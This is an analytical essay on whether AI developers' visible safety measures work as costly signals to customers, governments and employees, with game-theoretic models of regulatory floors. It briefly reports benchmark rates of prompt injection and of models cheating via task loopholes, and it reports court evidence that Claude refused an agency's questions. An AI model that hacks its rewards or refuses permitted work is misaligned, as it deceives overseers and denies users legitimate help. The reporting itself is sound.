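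Amodei said that no incident or specific risk had prompted the delay. The security work is a plausible reason for it, but Anthropic could have done that work without publishing an essay that also called for new laws. The announcement came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, as criticism from AI safety advocates mounted. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

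The rise doesn't prove that the pause was free, because a successful signal could well raise a company's value even after the company pays for it, as it does for a leader in the two-type model. We can't tell whether the pause set Anthropic apart without knowing whether a less careful developer's shares would have risen too. Outsiders cannot easily see when a training run begins, although the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to embed in their companies might be able to.

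### Anthropic's promise to pause

The November pause was strictly voluntary, because nine months earlier Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which other companies later copied, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how the exceptions to this promise grew. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version covered a much more ordinary situation, in which a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards,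 and if it did, it would make the case for regulation to the US government.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed the language that committed Anthropic to pausing. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The unconditional part includes keeping its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

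Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap lists specific goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. A Risk Report every three to six months assesses the danger from the company's models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on Anthropic adding little to existing risk. An outside party must review a report only if it concerns an extremely capable model and Anthropic deems the report significantly redacted.

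Anthropic's main reason was that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by The Next Web that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

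Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described this problem at Anthropic. He had felt pressure to find that the company's models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he did not think its judgements about them had been unreasonable. He saw no plausible way to secure model weights against states within about two years without stopping development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He thought the policy had worked better where its goals were ambitious but achievable. For example, it had got many departments to cooperate on making Claude harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky said he had never wanted responsible developers to slow down while others carried on, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it would.

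Critics replied that Anthropic had benefited from this impression. Some of its employees had told outsiders that the policy bound the company, and people had relied on this when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it. In the critics' view, a company may be right to drop an unworkable promise, but it should still lose some trust for having made it. Several still thought it better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it silently.

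Williams and Freund agree with the last point and largely accept Anthropic's reasons. They already thought the company was unlikely to pause. But they say a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies deployment will not get the same reaction. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

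### What a revisable promise can convey

A promise can separate leaders from laggards if laggards are more likely to want to break it. Suppose, as before, that a reputation as a leader is worth 6, and that a developer caught breaking its promise loses 10 in trust, staff and customers. A leader expects to want to break the promise one time in ten, and a laggard eight times in ten. If every breach is caught, the expected loss from making the promise is 1 for the leader and 8 for the laggard, so only the leader makes it.

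Now suppose that an escape clause, or the right to revise the text first, lets the developer avoid the penalty half the time. The laggard's expected penalty falls to 4, which is less than 6, so it makes the promise too. The expected penalty is *bqL*, where *b* is the chance that a developer will want to break the promise, *q* is the chance that breaking it brings the penalty, and *L* is the size of the penalty. With these numbers, the penalty deters the laggard from making the promise only if *q* is at least three-quarters.

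Many readers of Anthropic's policy seem to have treated *q* as high, although the text allowed the company to lower its safeguards or change the policy. Anthropic changed the policy before it had to decide whether to pause, so nobody can tell whether it would have kept its word. The policy may still have expressed its writers' honest intentions. Rosenstock makes the general point that a company's ethics principles can be sincere without being a useful guide to what the company will do.

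Another weakness is that the developer measures its own trigger. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to pay for stronger safeguards or a pause only after a model reached a capability threshold, and Anthropic judged whether it had. A laggard could have adopted the same policy and avoided the expense by testing less thoroughly or interpreting the results generously. Outside testing would make this harder if the testers had enough access and the developer did not decide what counted as crossing the threshold.

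A promise that a developer can revise is still informative if the revisions are public, because it shows what the developer currently intends and gives staff and critics a text to compare with what happens. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal, dated February 2026, was to build an internal method for getting past the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons misuse. The method had to find at least as many weaknesses as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic says it finished on 6 October 2026.

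This goal is harder to fudge than a promise of "appropriate safeguards" because it has a date and a comparison group. But Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and judged the result. Finishing three months early could mean that the staff worked hard or that the target was easy. The next public test is a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which the company plans to produce by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

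### The charge that safety is marketing

Some critics think the policy was never more than advertising. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also argues that the company has focused on possible future catastrophes at the expense of preventing harm from existing products, such as the harm caused by ordinary chatbot errors.

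Some of Anthropic's statements suggest that it uses safety practices to influence how others see it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. A costly signal is a form of marketing that works because the substance behind it is expensive to imitate, so evidence that a company advertises its safety work doesn't show that the work is hollow. Takshashila Institution's *Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward* (2026) describes a stage of company behaviour called "competitive safety signalling", in which firms emphasise their frameworks partly to stand out from rivals. It puts OpenAI's 2019 delay of the full GPT-2 model in an earlier stage. OpenAI gave possible misuse as its reason, but the delay itself doesn't show whether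 the company also cared how it looked.

If Anthropic's safety work were only for show, one would expect the company to drop it once it became expensive. The withdrawal of the pause commitment fits this prediction, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in the same period does not. The dispute arose because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk days after the withdrawal, the first time an American company had received that label. A developer that cared only about sales would have had good reason to give in. However, the refusal concerned how a customer may use the model, so it is better evidence that the company is willing to bear a loss than that its models are safe.

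The safeguards against biological weapons are also hard to reconcile with the veneer theory. Karnofsky says they required work from many departments, and that they sometimes block legitimate requests and annoy paying customers. This is an insider's testimony, but customers can observe the blocked requests themselves.

### What developers publish about safety spending

Comparing developers' safety spending would be a direct way to settle such arguments, but the published figures are sparse and come mostly from the companies. In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and would move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Outsiders cannot work out what share of the company's effort these transfers represent without knowing how many employees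 already did this work, how large the whole staff is and how long the transfers will last.

Outsiders also struggle to verify how much money or computing power a developer devotes to safety. Company accounts don't have to list safety as a separate expense, so even an audited total for research and development would not show how much went to safety. Computing power is easier to define, but only the developer and its suppliers can see how much a team uses. OpenAI's 2023 promise specified a percentage and a period, but outsiders still had to rely on former staff and unnamed sources to learn whether the company kept it.

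Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for the goals in its Roadmap. Such a promise would be easier to check if Anthropic stated it in a specific unit, such as hours of use of a particular chip, and let an outside auditor read the usage records. The auditor would also need a rule for which work counts as safety. Protecting model weights from theft reduces the danger of misuse but also protects the company's most valuable property, and training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. A developer that could classify all such work as safety could report a large increase in safety spending without changing its work.

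## Finding out who rewards visible safety

In the two-type model, a developer earned 6 more if customers believed it was a leader. A real developer earns this reward only if a customer, an official or a job applicant decides differently after seeing a safety measure. If nobody does, the reward is zero and even a leader would lose money by paying for the signal. The reward can also be negative, since a restriction on how people may use a model might please some customers but lose the developer a government contract.

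### What a customer can check

Customers provide a developer's revenue and can switch to a competitor. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users of AI chat assistants, found that people routinely use two or three platforms, which suggests that switching is easy. A customer who wanted to reward a careful developer could do so quickly.

A business has reason to pay for reliability and data security because it bears much of the damage when a model fails. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe. If a developer's extra care spared the world $1 billion in expected damage, spread evenly over 8 billion people, one customer's share of the benefit would be 12.5 cents. The customer also cannot test whether the care would work, and cancelling one subscription would hardly change what the developer does. Some customers might pay anyway because they care about other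 people, and a bank with 50,000 subscriptions has more influence than a single user. But most users notice safeguards against biological weapons only when one blocks a legitimate request, and a customer's willingness to pay for reliability or data security is a poor guide to what they would pay for those safeguards.

### What users say they would pay for

The best evidence of what users would pay for is about privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans and could refuse both. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether people could review the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

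Zou estimated the dollar value of each feature by dividing its effect on the chance that someone would choose a plan by the effect of a one-dollar increase in the monthly price. An extra dollar a month lowered the chance by about 1 percentage point, and ruling out human review raised it by 11.6 points. By this method, users valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and avoiding training on their conversations at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

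These answers were about hypothetical plans, and in practice the users did less to protect their privacy than their answers suggested. More than 80 per cent said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Roughly 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Users who did know had adopted 0.34 more protective tools, out of a possible five, than otherwise similar users who didn't. Each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools.

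A developer that wants to be rewarded for safety faces the same difficulty. Participants in the experiment could take each plan's description as true, but real customers have to hear about a safety measure and believe the developer's description of it before they will pay for it. However, none of Zou's three features concerns dangerous capabilities, and no published experiment appears to have measured how much customers would pay for safety itself.

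*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) presented 829 people in the United States, Australia, China and Germany with pairs of AI systems that had different ethical traits, for medical, financial or educational use. A similar experiment could measure how much customers would pay for safety by adding a price to each system and varying two things separately: how often the model makes harmful mistakes in the customer's own work, and how well outside testers rate its protection against a catastrophe. If the experimenters described a model only as "safe", participants might assume that it was also more accurate and pay for the accuracy.

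Real money would make the answers more believable. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers picked one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least what it cost to provide received access at that cost. The bid could not change the price, so participants had no reason to misstate what the assistant was worth to them. Someone who valued it at $8 would miss a good deal if she bid $4 and it cost $5, and would overpay if she bid $12 and it cost $10. Researchers could use this procedure with two randomly assigned groups, show only one of them favourable results from an outside safety test, and compare the average bids. They would need to repeat the experiment with corporate purchasing managers, who answer to colleagues and insurers and may value such evidence differently.

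### How customers reacted to the Pentagon dispute

In late February 2026, customers had an unusual chance to reward one developer and punish another when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons reached a crisis. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI took over a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million. Some social media users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States.

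*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as on the day before. Claude's American downloads rose by 37 per cent on the Friday and by a further 51 per cent on the Saturday. Its in-app purchase revenue rose by 28 and 25 per cent on the same two days, so some of the newcomers were willing to pay.

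The effect on ChatGPT's total use was much smaller. Its daily American users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and 5 per cent on the Sunday, but were still only 2 per cent below the previous week, so part of the fall may have been an ordinary weekend dip. Visits to its American website fell further, to 17 per cent below the previous week. Claude's percentages look large partly because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times bigger.

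Claude was also rising before the dispute. Lee puts it at 124th in the App Store on 28 January and more than 20 places below the top on 22 February. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* says it was 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, and had stayed in the top ten ever since. The two accounts therefore disagree about how much of the climb came before the dispute. American downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by 9 per cent at the same time.

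How long the reaction lasted is also uncertain. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear, and 9to5Mac later wrote that the backlash had only briefly pushed Claude to the top.

People who switched may have objected to surveillance, to autonomous weapons, to the Trump administration or to OpenAI. Public opinion seems to have turned against OpenAI more than it turned towards Anthropic. Pulsar's "narrative score", cited by Digiday, rose from 61.2 to 63.9 for Anthropic but fell from 55.5 to 49.3 for OpenAI. A developer that hopes to gain from its own restraint may therefore need a rival to do something unpopular at the same time.

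Over a longer period, many more businesses began using Anthropic. According to Ramp spending data reported by Digiday, 56 per cent of organisations that paid for generative AI in March 2026 used Anthropic, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. Safety may have contributed to the rise, but so may the quality of the product. Zou found that Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding tasks, although only 7 per cent of users relied on it most overall. A researcher could isolate the effect of the dispute by comparing businesses whose AI contracts came up for renewal just before it with those whose contracts came up just after, but this would still measure the response to a political quarrel rather than to a safety test.

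### Whether safety ratings reach buyers

A rating can spare customers the work of judging safety themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies from A to F, with the stated aim of creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Seven outside experts volunteer to assess each company on 37 indicators in six areas, and they may weight the indicators as they see fit. They use public material and the companies' survey answers, and the institute averages their grades. The July 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June.

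| Developer | Grade, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

The three highest-ranked companies did best on information sharing, where Anthropic received a B+ and the other two a B-. They did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of far more capable AI. None of the three got more than a D+ there, and the other six companies all failed. We would expect this pattern if developers put their effort where outsiders can see it. But publishing documents is much easier than working out how to control a system that doesn't exist yet, so the pattern might look the same even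 if no developer were trying to impress outsiders.

After Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the reviewers accused it and three other companies of "moving goalposts", but its overall letter grade didn't change. A company that watched only that grade would have seen no penalty. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for its military work, while the Pentagon was trying to exclude it for the limits it placed on that work.

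There is little sign that the index influences consumers. Zou asked users to rank the providers they trusted after the institute had published three editions of its index, with Anthropic leading the latest. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41 per cent put it in their top three, compared with 54 per cent for ChatGPT and 60 per cent for Gemini among people who didn't use those. Among Claude's users, the figure was 76 per cent, and people who ranked both assistants put Claude above ChatGPT by 59 to 41. Using Claude may have led people to trust it, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

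Business buyers have another reason to be wary of the index, which grades companies rather than the individual models buyers choose. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. For example, a company could earn credit for protecting whistleblowers and still sell a model that is easy to trick.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on a TechCrunch report, describes a newer rating that buyers can use to compare models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, in December 2026. One benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of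 the time against an open Nvidia model. Another benchmark measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole in its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 per cent of the time.

Differences this large matter to a business that lets a model read its email or write its software, so this tracker has a better chance of influencing purchases than the institute's index. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes it will start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer. Such a race would probably focus on faults that cost customers money. The tracker also covers chemical and biological misuse, and safeguards against it weakened under sustained pressure, but few buyers would lose money as a result.

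Researchers could test whether a rating changes purchases by showing it to a randomly chosen half of a large group of business buyers before they choose a supplier. Comparing a company's sales before and after a new edition of the ratings would be less reliable, because customers and reviewers might both be reacting to the same news, as might have happened when xAI's grade fell from D to F.

### What governments can give

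Governments can learn more about a developer's safety than customers can. They can ask for confidential access to a model, test it with classified information and, where the law allows, demand documents. They can reward a developer with contracts, lighter supervision or a hearing when they write rules, and punish it by blocking a release or excluding it from public work.

Before the dispute, in late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Its safety reputation may have helped, but such a clearance depends heavily on whether a supplier can protect secrets, and a developer could do that very well while doing little about the dangers of its models.

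The US government has also restricted Anthropic, the safest-rated developer, in much the same way as its closest rival, OpenAI. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the models' cyberattack abilities. OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess what the model could do. These restrictions don't show that Anthropic's reputation earned it gentler treatment. Officials were worried about the models' capabilities, which can be dangerous even when the developer is careful.

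A developer may instead hope to gain influence over new rules. California's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework resembles what the leading developers were already doing voluntarily. Legislators may have trusted those developers, or they may have copied existing practice because it was convenient.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

The clearest government response to a developer's restrictions is the Pentagon's attempt to exclude Anthropic. On 3 March 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations allowed the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

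A federal court in Northern California issued the first ruling in August, Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements about AI policy, which the Constitution protects. The court permanently barred the government from enforcing that designation.

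On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the law at issue in California. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the California case's law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas this one covers "any person". The majority therefore didn't require hostile intent. It also found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a particular contract term, and that its public advocacy on AI safety played no part.

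Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the court's majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA, too, required malicious intent.

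On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the surviving designation as an active requirement.

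The two courts disagreed about what the government was punishing. The California court thought it was Anthropic's public statements, which would mean that a developer takes a legal and commercial risk by talking about the dangers of AI. The appeals court thought it was a limit on what the customer could do with the product. A hospital might welcome a model's refusal as caution, while a general may see the same refusal as a defect, so a developer that sells the model to both cannot count on the same reward from each.

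Neither account means that the government punishes developers for testing their models or securing them against theft. The content of Anthropic's limits may not fully explain its exclusion. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI claimed that its own contract contained the safeguards Anthropic had failed to obtain. If so, the Pentagon could accept similar limits from another supplier, perhaps because of how that supplier worded or negotiated them.

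A developer's opponents can also use its warnings about AI against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with President Trump urged the appeals court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose. A developer that tries to show it is careful by describing its technology as dangerous may convince some officials only of the danger.

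One dispute between one company and one administration can't establish how governments respond to safety spending. Researchers could learn more by comparing many public tenders that award points for outside safety tests with similar ones that don't, to see whether safer suppliers win more often. They could also ask purchasing officials to score fictitious bids that are identical except for randomly assigned safety evidence and limits on use. This experiment would distinguish officials who dislike safety work from those who dislike limits on how they may use the model.

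### What employees can see and withhold

Employees can judge whether a developer's safety work is real better than customers or most officials can, because they see which projects get computing power and whether managers listen to warnings. Recruits know less, but they can ask friends who work there. Experienced researchers are scarce, so a developer has reason to care where they prefer to work.

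Claims to recruits are also more credible than the same claims to customers. A careless developer that attracts safety-minded researchers with false assurances will employ people who can discover the truth within months, leave and tell others. That risk gives it some reason not to pretend. The deterrent is weaker where former staff cannot speak freely, and the absence of complaints from them isn't good evidence that they were satisfied. The Future of Life Institute, for example, criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

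Surveys show that researchers care about safety in general. In a 2016 survey, 47 per cent of AI researchers thought the field should give safety a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found significantly more support in a later survey, although it warns that the two surveys defined safety differently. Neither result shows that researchers would turn down a better-paid job to work for a safer employer.

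An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) tested something a little closer to choosing an employer. AI researchers imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and believing that its largest model had subjective experiences. One group read that the company had safeguards, another that it had none, and a third read nothing about them. The researchers rated their support for the project from -2 to 2. Average support was 0.54 with safeguards, 0.52 with no information and -0.60 without safeguards. More than half opposed the project when the company had no safeguards, compared with about a fifth when they read nothing about safeguards.

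These researchers penalised a stated lack of safeguards but gave almost no extra credit for having them. They seem to have assumed that a company that said nothing had safeguards, whereas in a separating outcome observers would infer that it lacked them. If recruits reason the same way, a developer has more to gain from avoiding a scandal than from publicising its precautions. However, the experiment concerned the welfare of a possibly conscious AI rather than accidents or misuse, and opposing a project is easier than resigning from it.

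Employees can also express their views without leaving. In July 2026, employees of AI developers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A signature is some evidence of what a person believes, and stronger evidence if their employer might hold it against them. It is much weaker evidence of where they would choose to work. An employee who wants the whole industry to slow down may see no point in joining a rival that is moving just as fast, and may think protest is more effective from inside. The number of signatures also depends on how many people work at each company and how safe they feel signing. To test whether signing predicts job choice, a researcher would have to follow the signatories for a year or two and compare their moves with those of colleagues in similar jobs who didn't sign.

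People who resign over safety usually give up more than people who sign a letter. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 after complaining about computing power for his team and joined Anthropic, so Anthropic gained an experienced researcher partly because of how he judged a rival. But Anthropic has also lost people, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that month that he left before his equity vested, meaning before all his shares became his to keep. In November, Zvi's *AI #195* listed a pledge by Coxon to donate his equity, so he had apparently kept some.

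Coxon's resignation is a reminder that a developer with a reputation for safety may recruit people who hold it to an unusually high standard, so more of them may leave in protest than at a company whose staff expected little. Counting public resignations would then make the first company look worse even if it were more careful. The count also omits applicants who never joined and employees who left quietly.

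Other evidence comes from people with an interest in the answer. Amodei has asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. His request suggests that some choose it for its safety practices, but doesn't show how many. Freedman's view that OpenAI's August pause kept researchers from leaving is an informed guess about what would have happened without it.

A job-choice experiment would test these stories. Researchers looking for work could choose between pairs of hypothetical offers that vary at random in salary, access to computing power and the employer's safety record. If they liked a $400,000 offer from a developer with independent safety tests as much as a $440,000 offer from one without, the tests would be worth $40,000 a year to them. A developer with 300 such researchers could save $12 million a year in salaries, which would be part of the reward for its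 visible safety spending. Developers' existing records of accepted and declined offers would show whether people act on the preferences they express.

### Ranking the three audiences

The evidence is strongest for customers, because there is a large experiment on what they would pay for and a record of what they did after a public dispute. The experiment was about privacy and the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so the case that customers reward visible safety is good for data protection, plausible for reliability and almost nonexistent for protection against catastrophes.

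Employees rank second. They know the most, and some have given up money or a job over safety, but the evidence is mainly opinions, individual resignations and a hypothetical experiment on a different topic. This ranking could easily change if a developer opened its hiring records, and employees may care more about catastrophic risk than customers do.

Of the three possible sources of rewards, governments rank last, although their response is the best documented. The courts have examined the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in detail, but they describe a penalty for speech or for restrictions on use. There is no comparable case in which a developer's safety spending clearly won it a contract or a lighter rule.

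## Working out who gains from a uniform floor

If customers or officials reward visible safety, leaders have to keep spending to deter imitators, and they might hope that a legal minimum would relieve them of this. The calculations below check whether it would by adding rules to the two-type model. In that model, a reputation as a leader is worth 6, a unit of visible safety costs a leader 1 and a laggard 2, and leaders stand out by buying three units while laggards buy none. Because the industry is invented, the calculations can show who gains and who loses, but not how much real companies would.

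### A floor makes it dearer to stand out

Suppose a law requires every developer to buy one unit. A laggard pays 2 for it and customers still recognise it as a laggard, so its net return falls from 0 to −2. Three units are no longer enough to set a leader apart, because a laggard that already has the compulsory unit could buy two more for 4 and gain 6 if customers then took it for a leader. Leaders need a fourth unit to deter this, which lowers their net return from 3 to 2.

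With a floor of *f*, a leader always buys *f* + 3 units, three more than the law requires, and is left with 3 − *f*. A laggard is left with −2*f*. Raising the floor therefore never removes the incentive to signal, and it makes both types worse off, with the laggard losing twice as much as the leader.

The public may still want the floor. Suppose, as before, that each unit spares the public 1.5 in expected harm. In an industry of six leaders and four laggards, a floor of one unit makes each developer buy one more unit, so the public gains 15 in total. The leaders lose 6 in total and the laggards lose 8, so the public's gain slightly exceeds the industry's loss of 14, even though no developer would vote for the rule.

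These returns leave out what a developer earns from customers who think it is a laggard. If a laggard earns 5 from them, it can pay for the compulsory unit and stay in business. If it earns only 1, it loses money and leaves. It would come back and pose as a leader if doing so took fewer than 3.5 units, so leaders must buy 3.5 units to set themselves apart, which leaves them a return of 2.5. They are still worse off than without a floor, unless they win enough of the laggard's former customers to make up the difference.

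### An exact standard can relieve leaders

Under an exact common standard, customers cannot tell developers apart, so they pay them all the same amount, based on the average. If 60 per cent of developers are leaders, each developer earns 3.6 before costs. After costs, a leader keeps more than the 3 it had without a rule if the standard is below 0.6 units.

| Rule | Leader buys | Leader keeps | Laggard buys | Laggard keeps |
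|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor of 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Floor of 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Exact standard of 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

Laggards gain far more from the exact standard than leaders do, so they should be its strongest supporters. The public loses because the ten developers together buy five units under the standard, down from 18 when leaders were signalling. As before, leaders can gain from being pooled with laggards only if leaders make up more than half the industry.

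The standard is also fragile, because a leader that found a way to publicise 1.7 units would keep 4.3 instead of 3.1, and a laggard would gain nothing by copying it. Something has to stop leaders from doing this, but a government would find it awkward to forbid extra safety tests, and developers that agreed not to publish any might break competition law.

### Two leaders competing for one prize

Leaders may also spend to outdo each other. Suppose two equal leaders compete for a contract worth 8, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined visible spending. If one spends *x* and the other *y*, the first expects to net

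8*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

Spending a little more is worthwhile as long as 8*y*/(*x* + *y*)² is greater than 1. If both spend the same amount, they reach that limit when each spends 2. Each then has an even chance of winning 8, so each nets 2 on average.

A floor of 1 changes nothing, because both leaders already spend more. With a floor of 3, each spends more for the same even chance and nets 1. Under a standard requiring each to spend exactly 1, each nets 3. Here too, each leader is tempted to break the standard, because spending 1.83 while the other kept to 1 would net it 3.34 and leave the other with 1.83.

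In both calculations, a floor on its own does not reduce what leaders spend for show, so a leader that asks for one must have some other reason. One possible reason is that the developers are in a race and safety spending slows them down, which needs a separate calculation. Other reasons apply even without a race.

### Raising rivals' costs

Suppose a laggard that pays 2 a unit replaces one of the two leaders. Without a floor, the remaining leader buys 1.78 units, wins two times in three and nets 3.56, while the laggard buys 0.89 units and nets 0.89. A floor of 1.5 hurts both of them because it forces the laggard to compete harder than it would choose to, and the leader's net falls to 2.57. But at a floor of 2.1, the laggard would lose money even with a 50% chance of winning, so it withdraws. The leader then buys 2.1 units, wins the contract for certain and nets 5.9.

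When a company gains from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, economists call this raising rivals' costs. In this example, the leader would oppose a moderate floor and support a strict one.

The tactic can work even if the rival stays in the market. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, studies two firms that sell the same product and can each adopt a cleaner technology. Using it costs the leading firm θ per unit of output and its rival θ + *c*, so *c* measures the leader's advantage. In one example, *c* is 1/4 and θ is either zero or 1/8. Without a rule, both firms use the dirty technology and each earns 0.111. If θ is 1/8 and the government makes both firms switch, the formulas give the leader a profit of 0.141 and the rival 0.016. The leader's profit rises by 27 per cent despite its higher costs, because the rival cuts its output and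 the price rises from 0.33 to 0.50. In this market, the leader gains from the rule whenever *c* is greater than θ.

*A Signalling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, notes that a stricter rule must reduce profits when firms are alike. A firm can benefit only if it complies more cheaply than its rivals, and it is more likely to benefit when competition is tough.

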